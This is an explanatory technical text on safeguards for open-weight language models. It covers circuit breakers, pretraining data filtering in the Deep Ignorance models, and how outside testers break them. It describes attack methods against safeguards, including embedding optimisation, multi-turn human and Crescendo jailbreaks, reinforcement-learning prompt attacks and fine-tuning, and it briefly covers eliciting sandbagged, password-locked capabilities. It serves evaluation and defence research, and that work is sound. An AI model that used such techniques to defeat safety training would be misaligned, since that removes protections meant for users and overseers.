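Zou and colleagues call their version of the technique representation rerouting. Like RMU, it retrains a model on two sets of text and compares its activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3 it also contains refusals, so that the training doesn't damage the model's existing refusals.

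Another difficulty was that Llama 3 usually refuses harmful requests, so it produces the activations of a refusal rather than those of a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed.

The training combines two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(new activations, original activations)) on circuit-breaker text

retain loss = ‖new activations − original activations‖ on retain-set text

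total loss = *c*₁ × rerouting loss + *c*₂ × retain loss

Early in training most of the weight is on rerouting, and it then shifts gradually towards the retain loss.

Suppose a harmful passage originally produced the activations (3, 4). Before training, the new activations are the same, so their cosine similarity to the originals is 1. If training turns them to (4, −3), the similarity is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/25 = 0, and the rerouting loss is also zero. Turning them further, to (−3, −4), would not reduce the loss, because it can't fall below zero. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, but training with it did not converge.

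The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained low-rank corrections to the first 21 layers. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples, or about 20 minutes on one Nvidia A100. When the technique works, the model may begin a harmful answer, but its activations soon turn away from their usual direction and the text becomes gibberish.

Zou and colleagues expected this to stop attacks not yet invented. They argued that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that produced it, so a developer needs to block only the harmful answers, not every possible prompt. One of their experiments suggests a limit, because when they trained models on a single category of harm, such as cybercrime, protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training text.

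### The released models and the original tests

The two released models are circuit-breaker versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gray Swan AI's model card for the second, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*, describes a method that prevents harmful content with "minimal capability degradation". The company kept the weights of a third model, Cygnet, private and offered access through a hosted service. Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breaking with other ways of controlling activations.

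Zou and colleagues tested all three on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with standard attacks and a classifier that judges whether the model complied. They also checked the classifier's judgements by hand. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, before and after treatment.

| Attack | Mistral | Llama 3 | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% | 0.0% |
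| Existing jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% → 6.8% | 8.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts that another language model refines (PAIR) | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Automated search for text (GCG) | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Edited activations | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% | 0.0% |
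| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% | 0.8% |

Circuit breaking reduced Llama 3's general ability only slightly. Its MMLU score fell from 65.6% to 65.0%, and its score on school mathematics from 78.6% to 78.5%, whereas TAR had almost eliminated the same model's mathematical ability. The treated Llama 3 rejected more harmless requests, 6.2% of a sample of 500 compared with 2.2% before, though Claude 3 Opus, a leading hosted model of the time, rejected 20.6%. Attacks on an adversarially trained Mistral model still succeeded 31.7% of the time on average, and that model scored noticeably worse in conversation.

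*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* claims protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks" in its abstract, but its conclusion limits the claim to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and gets one reply.

### Attacks on the input embeddings

A language model first turns each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each token in its vocabulary has one fixed list. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the text and feed in any numbers they like. In Llama 3 each list has 4,096 numbers, so an attacker who controls 20 token positions can adjust 81,920 numbers smoothly, using the gradient to work out which way to move each one.

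In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) questioned the low success rates for this attack. Research on image classifiers had shown that an attack with no limits on its continuous inputs should nearly always succeed, so a failure most likely means the attack is weak. In July 2024 they repeated the original test on both released models, with the original code and the same judge. They changed how the attack searches and where it starts, which raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3 without more computation. When they then checked 20 outputs for each request, taken at different points in the attack, and counted a success if any of them was harmful, the rate rose to 100% on both models.

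Some of that last increase comes from a more generous definition of success, which is reasonable because an attacker needs only one usable answer and can easily read 20. Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning, and they checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand. One of 20 outputs marked harmful was harmless, and three of 20 marked harmless were harmful, so the judge probably did not inflate the result. They thanked Zou and colleagues for releasing the code and models, which had considerably reduced the work of testing them.

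### Human testers and longer conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI had experienced testers attack the treated Llama 3 only through a chat window, with no view of the model's activations or probabilities. A tester had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. If the tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second tester started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it.

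Scale AI's testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests, in 13.9 minutes on average. At least one of six automated attacks worked on only 8.3% of them. Zou and colleagues had reported 0.0% for jailbreaks written by people, but their test used a fixed collection of existing prompts, whereas Scale AI's testers could see how the model responded and change their approach. About 92% of the successful attacks on the four defences in the study took more than one turn.

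Li, Han and colleagues caution against comparing these rates directly, because the human testers had several turns and the automated attacks had one. They also didn't give the testers the untreated Llama 3, so their experiment can't show how much circuit breaking slowed them down. But circuit breaking failed less often than the other two open defences they tested on Llama 3, which failed on 75.4% and 87.9% of the requests.

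Human attackers broke Cygnet more often than the released model, with a success rate of 70.4%, although Cygnet had scored better in every automated test. The Scale AI team needed Gray Swan AI's permission to test Cygnet and could reach it only through the hosted service. Without the weights, they could not have repeated Schwinn and Geisler's test on it, so the 7.9% figure for embedding attacks on Cygnet rests on the developers' own experiment.

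The testers also found the treated Llama 3 frustrating to use. In an optional survey, some complained that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, and one wrote that the defence would block legitimate questions on neighbouring subjects. These are only a few people's impressions, but Zou and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals with 500 requests from everyday chatbot conversations, which may include few questions close to a dangerous subject.

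### Why conversations get through

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, made the missing comparison with untreated Llama 3 in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used an automated attack called Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. They made up to 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with at most ten turns per attempt. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the treated one.

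That is a small difference for so few attempts, and it varied widely between goals. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal, barely changed on several, and rose on another. Circuit breaking did better in *D-Judge* (2026), where it cut the average success rate of five other multi-turn attacks on the same base model from 45.6% to 17.0%. The technique gives some protection in longer conversations, but the amount depends heavily on the attack.

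To find out why Crescendo works, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the activations of harmful answers from those of harmless ones, using 2,400 examples of each from the data Zou and colleagues had used. The classifier was right on 99.9% of the single-turn examples it had not seen. They then took harmful answers from five successful conversations they had carried out by hand, and fed each answer back to the model after different amounts of the preceding conversation. The classifier labelled much more of an answer harmful when it followed a direct harmful request than when it followed the full conversation, after which most of the same words were labelled harmless. In most cases, adding just one earlier exchange produced a large part of this change.

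This undermines the argument that circuit breaking should stop unknown attacks. Zou and colleagues had assumed that a harmful answer produces much the same activations however the attacker obtains it. Here, an identical answer produced different activations depending on the conversation before it. The circuit breakers had learned to recognise harmful answers in single-turn examples, so they often failed to respond when the same kind of answer came at the end of a longer exchange.

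When the researchers put the whole conversation into a single message, the classifier gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the context matters more than the division into turns. They acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness, and they studied only one attack. A developer could add long conversations to the circuit-breaker set, but would then have to anticipate the kinds of context attackers might use, and one of the technique's main attractions was that it avoided that sort of guesswork.

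### Is an embedding attack a fair test?

The case against counting Schwinn and Geisler's result is that users of an ordinary hosted chatbot type text and can't send it arbitrary embeddings. Zou and colleagues called the attack "an unrealistically strong threat model", and Li, Han and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it manipulates the model's internals. The attack also doesn't separate good defences from bad ones. Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% success on three models without circuit breakers as well, so a developer who had to withstand the attack could hardly claim any jailbreak resistance.

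However, Zou and colleagues had published the weights, so anyone who downloads them can feed in whatever numbers they like. They had also run this test themselves, and had presented attacks on embeddings and activations as stand-ins for worst-case attackers. Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack is unrealistic for closed models, but consider it relevant to open ones and useful elsewhere as a sanity check. Later researchers have largely agreed with Schwinn and Geisler about how to test this kind of defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats their result as part of the standard that new activation-based defences have to meet, and Hossain and colleagues' toolkit for testing open models includes attacks on internal representations.

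The attack clearly refutes the published success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for embedding attacks. It also refutes any suggestion that someone with the weights can't get harmful answers out of these models, although the TAR developers' tests had already shown that fine-tuning can do this. But it is weak evidence about the models' resistance to text prompts, because a sequence of numbers that breaks the model may not correspond to anything a person could type.

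An attack in ordinary text has since succeeded against circuit breakers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. For circuit breakers, the researchers had a language model propose prompts and learn, through reinforcement learning, from how well each one worked. This attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. The researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, checked all their attacks by hand to confirm they had not merely fooled the automatic judge.

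That result makes the dispute over embeddings much less important, because the claim about text fails too. It doesn't show how much protection the technique gives against attackers with few resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed themselves a large amount of computing, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Zou and colleagues had stated no limit on the attacker's resources, so an attack that needs a lot of computing counts against their claim as much as one that needs little. A narrower claim, such as that the model resists a fixed set of automated attacks with their default settings, would fit the evidence better. The Scale AI study rules out claiming that the model resists skilled people who have half an hour to attack it.

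### Uses since 2025

Most researchers now treat circuit breaking as a useful protection that should be combined with others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, finds that it significantly lowers the success of most attacks but doesn't always stop them. O'Brien and colleagues added it to some of their filtered *Deep Ignorance* models because, unlike filtering, it can stop a model from using dangerous documents in the prompt. *D-Judge* combines it with software that rewrites the model's replies so that an automated attacker can't easily tell whether it is making progress. The combination reduced the average success of the five multi-turn attacks to 3.0%, compared with 17.0% for circuit breaking alone and 10.7% for rewriting alone. It suits a hosted service, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the rewriting.

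Other developers have changed the losses to try to improve results. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested one such method, X-Boundary, and found that it lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks, but the rate remained well above zero.

Researchers have also used circuit breaking to make difficult test cases for methods that look for hidden abilities. In these experiments, a model answers certain questions well only when the prompt contains a password, and the tester tries to recover the ability without it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an edit to the activations that recovered 99% of the ability in a password-locked model without circuit breaking. After circuit breaking, the same edit made performance slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The password still unlocked the ability, but a tester who tried only those two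 methods could easily have concluded that the model lacked it.

Recent measurements differ on how well the technique works, even on its original models. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used 100 prompts from GCG, one of the attacks in the original tests. Llama 3 gave safe answers to 84% of them without the technique and only 65% with it, although the technique raised Mistral's rate from 44% to 74%. The Llama 3 result contradicts the large improvement that Zou and colleagues had measured. One possible reason is that the experiment used a different version of the technique. *From Detection to Refusal* describes circuit breaking as steering the model towards a fixed refusal direction, which representation rerouting doesn't do.

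*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a discrepancy between the released weights and the published recipe. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, the released Llama 3 checkpoint scored 7.20, compared with 6.44 for the untreated model. Safety training rarely improves conversation, and Zou and colleagues had found a slight decline. When the *AnchorRep* researchers trained their own model with the official recipe, its score fell by 0.18. They did not look for the cause, and used their retrained model in their main comparison. Schwinn and Geisler's results still apply to the checkpoint they attacked, but anyone judging the recipe should also test a retrained model. Outsiders could notice the difference only because Zou and colleagues had published both the weights and the code.

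## Missing-knowledge claims and the matched models of Deep Ignorance

RMU, TAR and circuit breaking all modify a finished model, so anyone can compare the treated model with the original. A developer who filters the data before pretraining has no original model to compare with, so they can't tell whether a low score comes from the filter or from a weak model unless they also train a matching model on the unfiltered text.

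The *Deep Ignorance* models show how much an unmatched comparison could overstate a filter's effect. On the 868 WMDP biology questions that are hard to guess, one of the filtered models scores 34.0% and the matched unfiltered model scores 43.0%, so the filter accounts for a drop of nine points. Comparing the filtered model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size that scores 64.6%, would suggest a drop of 31 points. O'Brien and colleagues think the other 22 points are probably because other developers trained on far more text and tuned their training more carefully.

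Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, has no matched model trained without the filter. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people. Another team later fine-tuned it on some of the missing genomes and improved some of its hazardous abilities. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. We therefore can't tell how much ability the filter removed or what share of it the fine-tuning restored.

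### How the twins were made

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then, in a final stage, on 50 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-answering exercises. They included more science than usual in the final stage so that the unfiltered model would do better on WMDP, which gave the filter more knowledge to keep out of the filtered models. The compute contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000.

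The filter in Deep Ignorance has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out of papers on the dangerous subjects. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant, which isn't surprising since the list includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics". In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checks the flagged documents and clears those that look harmless.

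The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Even using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

A filtered model that reads its remaining text once sees fewer tokens than its unfiltered counterpart and may do worse for that reason alone. Deep Ignorance therefore repeated a little of the filtered models' text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. In the weak filter's final stage, it also replaced the removed documents with ones that had been flagged but then cleared by the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, so a low score was less likely to reflect a general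 shortage of science.

The suite's 18 models fall into five groups:

| Group | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, fully trained | 1 | Twin for the filtered models |
| Filtered, fully trained | 5 | Comparing filters of different strengths |
| Stopped before the final stage | 4 (1 unfiltered) | Finding out when differences appear |
| Circuit breaking added | 6 (2 unfiltered) | Comparing and combining the two techniques |
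| Strong filter plus deliberately false biology | 2 | Testing whether misinformation adds protection |

Because there are several unfiltered models, it is easy to compare a filtered model with the wrong one. The table on EleutherAI's release page compares every model with the fully trained unfiltered one. By that comparison, the strongly filtered model that stopped before the final stage of training scores 9.7 points lower on the multiple-choice questions. It scores only 5.0 points lower than its proper match, the unfiltered model that stopped at the same point. The other 4.7 points come from the final stage, which the filtered model never had.

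### Scores before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues asked the WMDP questions in two formats. The first is ordinary multiple choice, on the same 868 questions. In the second, the completion format, the model never sees the four options together, which rules out tricks that depend on comparing them. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length and takes the most probable. The completion format works for 1,076 of the questions, and chance level is again 25%.

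Some of the models with circuit breaking also received latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its activations. The last column gives the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
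| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 56.6% |

The strong filter lowers the model's score to chance in the completion format, but both filtered models score about ten points above chance in multiple choice. They may have kept some knowledge, or they may be using clues in the answer options. The filters reduce general ability only slightly, and the weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test.

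The extra-weak filter uses the same two stages but removes a document only if the classifier scores it as more likely dangerous than not. It removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training stage and 2.02% in the final one, yet achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in both formats. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing a small set of clearly relevant documents, and the strong filter removed many more for a smaller additional gain.

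The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. After correcting for random guessing, its multiple-choice score of 43.0% implies that it could answer about 24% of the questions, compared with about 12% for the weakly filtered model and about 53% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The suite measures the effect of filtering cleanly, but filtering had much less knowledge to prevent here than it would in a competitive model.

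### Fine-tuning attacks

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models with four fine-tuning runs, two that changed every weight and two that used LoRA. They trained the models on the WMDP project's biology papers, which include the sources of the questions. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to the ordinary model's level early in the attack, but the filtered models stayed below it for all 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The longest attack in the ten earlier papers they reviewed ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

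Deep Ignorance also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' WMDP scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that those models lacked the knowledge.

To check that their main attack was demanding, the researchers tried another source of text, the 80,000 final-stage documents that their classifier rated most dangerous. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised scores less than the WMDP papers did. However, the researchers' graphs average the four main runs, so Qi and colleagues' objection to TAR's averages applies here too.

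The attack was also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the reported 17 hours on two processors as the total for all four runs. On that reading, a single run that changes every weight would cost about $50 for an attacker who already has suitable text.

A matched pair makes it possible to express an attack's success as a share of the unfiltered model's advantage:

share recovered = (filtered model after attack − filtered model before) ÷ (unfiltered model − filtered model before)

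One of the experiments provides exact figures for this. The researchers worried that the filter might have removed exam-style biology text, leaving the filtered models worse at taking tests rather than more ignorant. They therefore trained a filtered model and its twin on 98,764 multiple-choice exercises, after applying the blocklist to them. If we treat this as a mild attack, the filtered model rose from 33.87% to 35.83%, and the unfiltered model had started at 43.55%:

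(35.83 − 33.87) ÷ (43.55 − 33.87) = 1.96 ÷ 9.68 = 20%

The exercises taught both models to take tests a little better but restored none of the difference between them. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, to 45.62%, so the gap afterwards was 9.79 points, slightly more than before. The filtered model seems to have regained a fifth of the missing knowledge only when it is compared with the unfiltered model before that training. A tester should therefore run the same attack on both models and report two comparisons. Comparing the attacked filtered model with the original unfiltered model shows how close the attacker gets to an ordinary model, while comparing the two attacked models shows how much of the filter's effect survives.

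O'Brien and colleagues plotted the results of the 10,000-step attacks but did not tabulate the final scores, so calculating a precise share for those attacks would require repeating the runs. Anyone can do this because both matched models are public.

### The rescaling test

In their rescaling test, Rosati and colleagues trained the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered twin on some of the WMDP biology questions, then tested them on others. The unfiltered model scored 60.0% on the new questions, and the filtered model scored 45.3%, which rose to 54.0% after rescaling. Rescaling closed 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap, or 59%.

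Rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing the answers it gives when released. Suppose a model multiplies two of its weights, 2 and 3, to get 6. If the weights were 20 and 0.3, the product and the model's answers would be the same. But the gradient of the product with respect to each weight is the value of the other weight. At a learning rate of 0.01, a training step meant to raise the product changes the first pair to 2.03 and 3.02, with a product of about 6.13. The same step changes the second pair to 20.003 and 0.5, with a product of about 10, so the second version learns much faster.

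Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the unfiltered model to slow its learning. It then took 225 steps to reach 60% on its training questions, compared with 125 before rescaling and 150 for the original filtered model. So a model trained on all the dangerous documents looked more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", where "parameterization" means the numerical form of the weights.

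That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one. Each model had three runs, and scores varied by several points, so the gap could be real or due to chance. The main comparison also speeds up only the filtered model. An attacker would use the fastest version of whichever model they had, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. The attack also used plain gradient descent for 293 steps, and Rosati and colleagues note that other training methods need a separate analysis.

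The test confirms that a single attack speed is poor evidence of missing knowledge. The mathematical argument gives another reason for caution, because perfect filtering keeps everything in the removed documents out of the weights but doesn't limit how much the model's other knowledge will help it learn the subject later.

Another group has used the suite to find out which parts of an attacker's text help the model most. For *Bergson* (2026), a software library that traces a model's abilities back to its training data, researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP papers. They scored each token by how much it had helped the model answer biology questions, then retrained without the top 10%. The model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The useful information is evidently concentrated in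 a small part of the text. This supports the view that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the right documents, but it also means that someone who had them might need far fewer than 305 million tokens.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the WMDP collection. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt for each question included the abstract it was based on.

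Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but every defence tested failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts. An attacker with a downloaded copy can easily do both. However, the researchers gave the models exactly the right passage, which an attacker would first have to find.

The same weakness can be useful in a hosted service. A company could run one filtered model for everyone and give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a library of sensitive papers.

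The researchers trained two of the models on biology papers that Claude had rewritten with errors, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. These models learned slightly more slowly under attack, but training on the false papers often raised their WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering behaviour

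Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues had released two 1.7-billion-weight models, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues attacked both, with and without circuit breaking. A grading model scored the answers to 250 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether each answer complied with the request and how useful it would be.

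| Attack | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered, circuit breaking | Filtered, circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The filtered model behaved better than the unfiltered one when nobody attacked it. But after fine-tuning it was just as harmful, and it was more easily led by examples in the prompt. Filtering helped against fine-tuning when combined with circuit breaking, but not consistently in the other combinations tested. The two models may also not be perfectly matched, because the filtered checkpoint's file name suggests that its developers rephrased some training text as well as removing some.

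O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by separating knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. Rudeness and compliance require no particular fact, so a few examples are enough to show a fluent model which style to adopt. This explanation fits the results, but the results come from two sets of models that differ in size and were trained by different groups. A cleaner test would filter a subject and a behaviour out of the training data of otherwise identical models.

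The evidence so far suggests that a developer can filter out a subject and still train the model to refuse questions about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models that had missed most medical text during pretraining learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Some researchers have worried that filtering could make models worse at refusing, because a model may need to understand a harmful subject to recognise requests about it. This result makes that less of a concern, at least when the filter removes knowledge.

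### Matched models of other sizes

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size. Other researchers have since trained matched models across a range of sizes, mostly smaller, often using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They agree that filtering affects larger models more, at least before an attack. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that removing medical documents from the training data left a 1.8-billion-weight model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents lowered that fraction to 1/7,000.

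It is less clear how well the effect survives fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, filtering clearly damaged the model's predictions about viral proteins and left its other predictions almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which took $47 to $79 of computing, then restored its ability to model viral sequences. The cost rose with model size but was still trivial for anyone who had the data.

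Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more text to recover, as a share of their original training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* had found the opposite. They gave every model the same amount of original training text, whereas the earlier study gave larger models more. A developer can't assume that a filter tested on a small model will be harder to undo on a large one.

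Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give a reason to expect it to become easier. They trained chess models that read complete games but learned nothing directly from the moves players make when in check. In positions with more than one legal reply, one such model's highest-rated legal reply matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model had learned most of what it needed from the rest of the game, but it still gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check.

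The researchers then trained the models on the missing moves. The models needed less than 1% of the training text that a new model would have needed to reach the same level, or 3.1–7.5% if we count a short warm-up that contained none of those moves. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much text as learning the real one, so much of the saving came from related knowledge. The saving grew as the models got better at chess overall. A language model with 7 billion weights followed the same pattern when it relearned Rust, a programming language the researchers had almost entirely filtered out of its training text.

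If dangerous biology works like this, a better model will trail its unfiltered twin by more but will need less text to catch up. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak for their size, so they may resist fine-tuning more than a competitive model would. This is a guess, because facts about pathogens are less regular than chess rules and programming languages, and a model can't work out an arbitrary fact just by being more capable in general.

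A developer might do better by working against the subject during pretraining as well as filtering it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to a billion weights on text without its most medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient

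*DETER* alternates steps that raise the loss on medical text with ordinary steps that repair most of the damage to everything else. At the largest model size, an attacker would need about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to bring a filtered model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered twin. The attacker would need 150,000 tokens after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million with *DETER*. General loss barely changed, though the model became somewhat worse at biology.

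The improvement is about twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens would fill only 64 steps of the size used to attack the *Deep Ignorance* models, and 100,000 tokens would fill about three. Filtering failed within the equivalent of about three steps in one experiment and held for 10,000 in another, probably largely because the researchers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but answering specialist questions requires learning the facts. A claim that filtering resists a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless readers know what was measured.

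### O'Brien's reassessment

By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who had led the filtering and pretraining, thought *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic about filtering. The paper had emphasised what filtering could achieve. In hindsight, O'Brien would have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

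O'Brien and colleagues had written in a footnote that a model would probably give limited help to attackers who can search for dangerous documents, since they could use the search tool themselves. O'Brien particularly regretted that footnote. Its claim was more plausible for the chatbots of mid-2025 than for the agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own. O'Brien knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a filtered model that can find and use papers might greatly help someone who could have read those papers unaided.

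None of this changes the measurements, and the original paper had already reported these failures, but O'Brien's view of how much they matter has changed. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models become more capable, and wants developers of open models to invest in methods that stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject as well as from learning about it.

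## Testing a released checkpoint fairly

Casper and colleagues report that outside testers usually find safeguards weaker than the developers claimed. Developers have reported safeguards that withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that they last several hundred fine-tuning steps at best. Casper and colleagues add that ordinary safety training and unlearning have consistently failed within dozens of steps, and that the safeguards that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

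Some of this gap may come from comparing examples with steps. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, which may make the gap look larger than it is. The difference in the TAR dispute came from how each side ran its tests, not from units, since both sides counted steps.

Testers can also overstate an attack's success, for example by counting an attack that leaves the model too damaged to be useful. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench toolkit addresses many of these problems. They tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights with nine attacks: six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one attack on the input embeddings. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each model and fine-tuning attack, or 6,720 trials in all. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the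 model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. In smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion weights, fine-tuning produced scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

### Reproduce the developer's number

A tester should first confirm which version of the checkpoint they have, score it with the developer's evaluation, and repeat at least one published attack with the developer's code. Otherwise, when a safeguard fails, nobody can tell whether it was weak or the tester made a mistake. When Qi and colleagues tested TAR, they could largely rule out a mistake because the developers' reported figures fell within the range that Qi's team found in repeated runs.

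Checking that a defence works before attacking it matters even more when the tester has to rebuild it from a published description. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and checked each one before running their main attacks. Their version of T-Vaccine, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, kept the harmfulness rate to 7% in a test where its developers had reported about 15%, so they had evidently not weakened it. Their version of RSN-Tune, which is meant to preserve refusals during harmless fine-tuning, had no measurable effect. The developers' original code had no effect either, so a copying error is an unlikely explanation. A third defence, SDD, did little at the learning rate its developers had published. Hossain and colleagues raised the rate fortyfold and then reproduced the published results only roughly.

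A tester who can't reproduce a number should ask the developer about it and publish the discrepancy. Released weights avoid most difficulties with reproduction because testers don't have to rebuild the model. Hossain and colleagues therefore used the developers' own weights for the five defended models among their 21.

### Search over attack settings

An attack with badly chosen settings can fail even against a model with no safeguard, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a model is resistant. In TamperBench, optimisation software chooses the settings for each trial based on earlier results. It varies the learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps (up to 1,024), the prompt format and, for LoRA, the size of the correction.

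The search should also cover the amount of training text. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made no difference.

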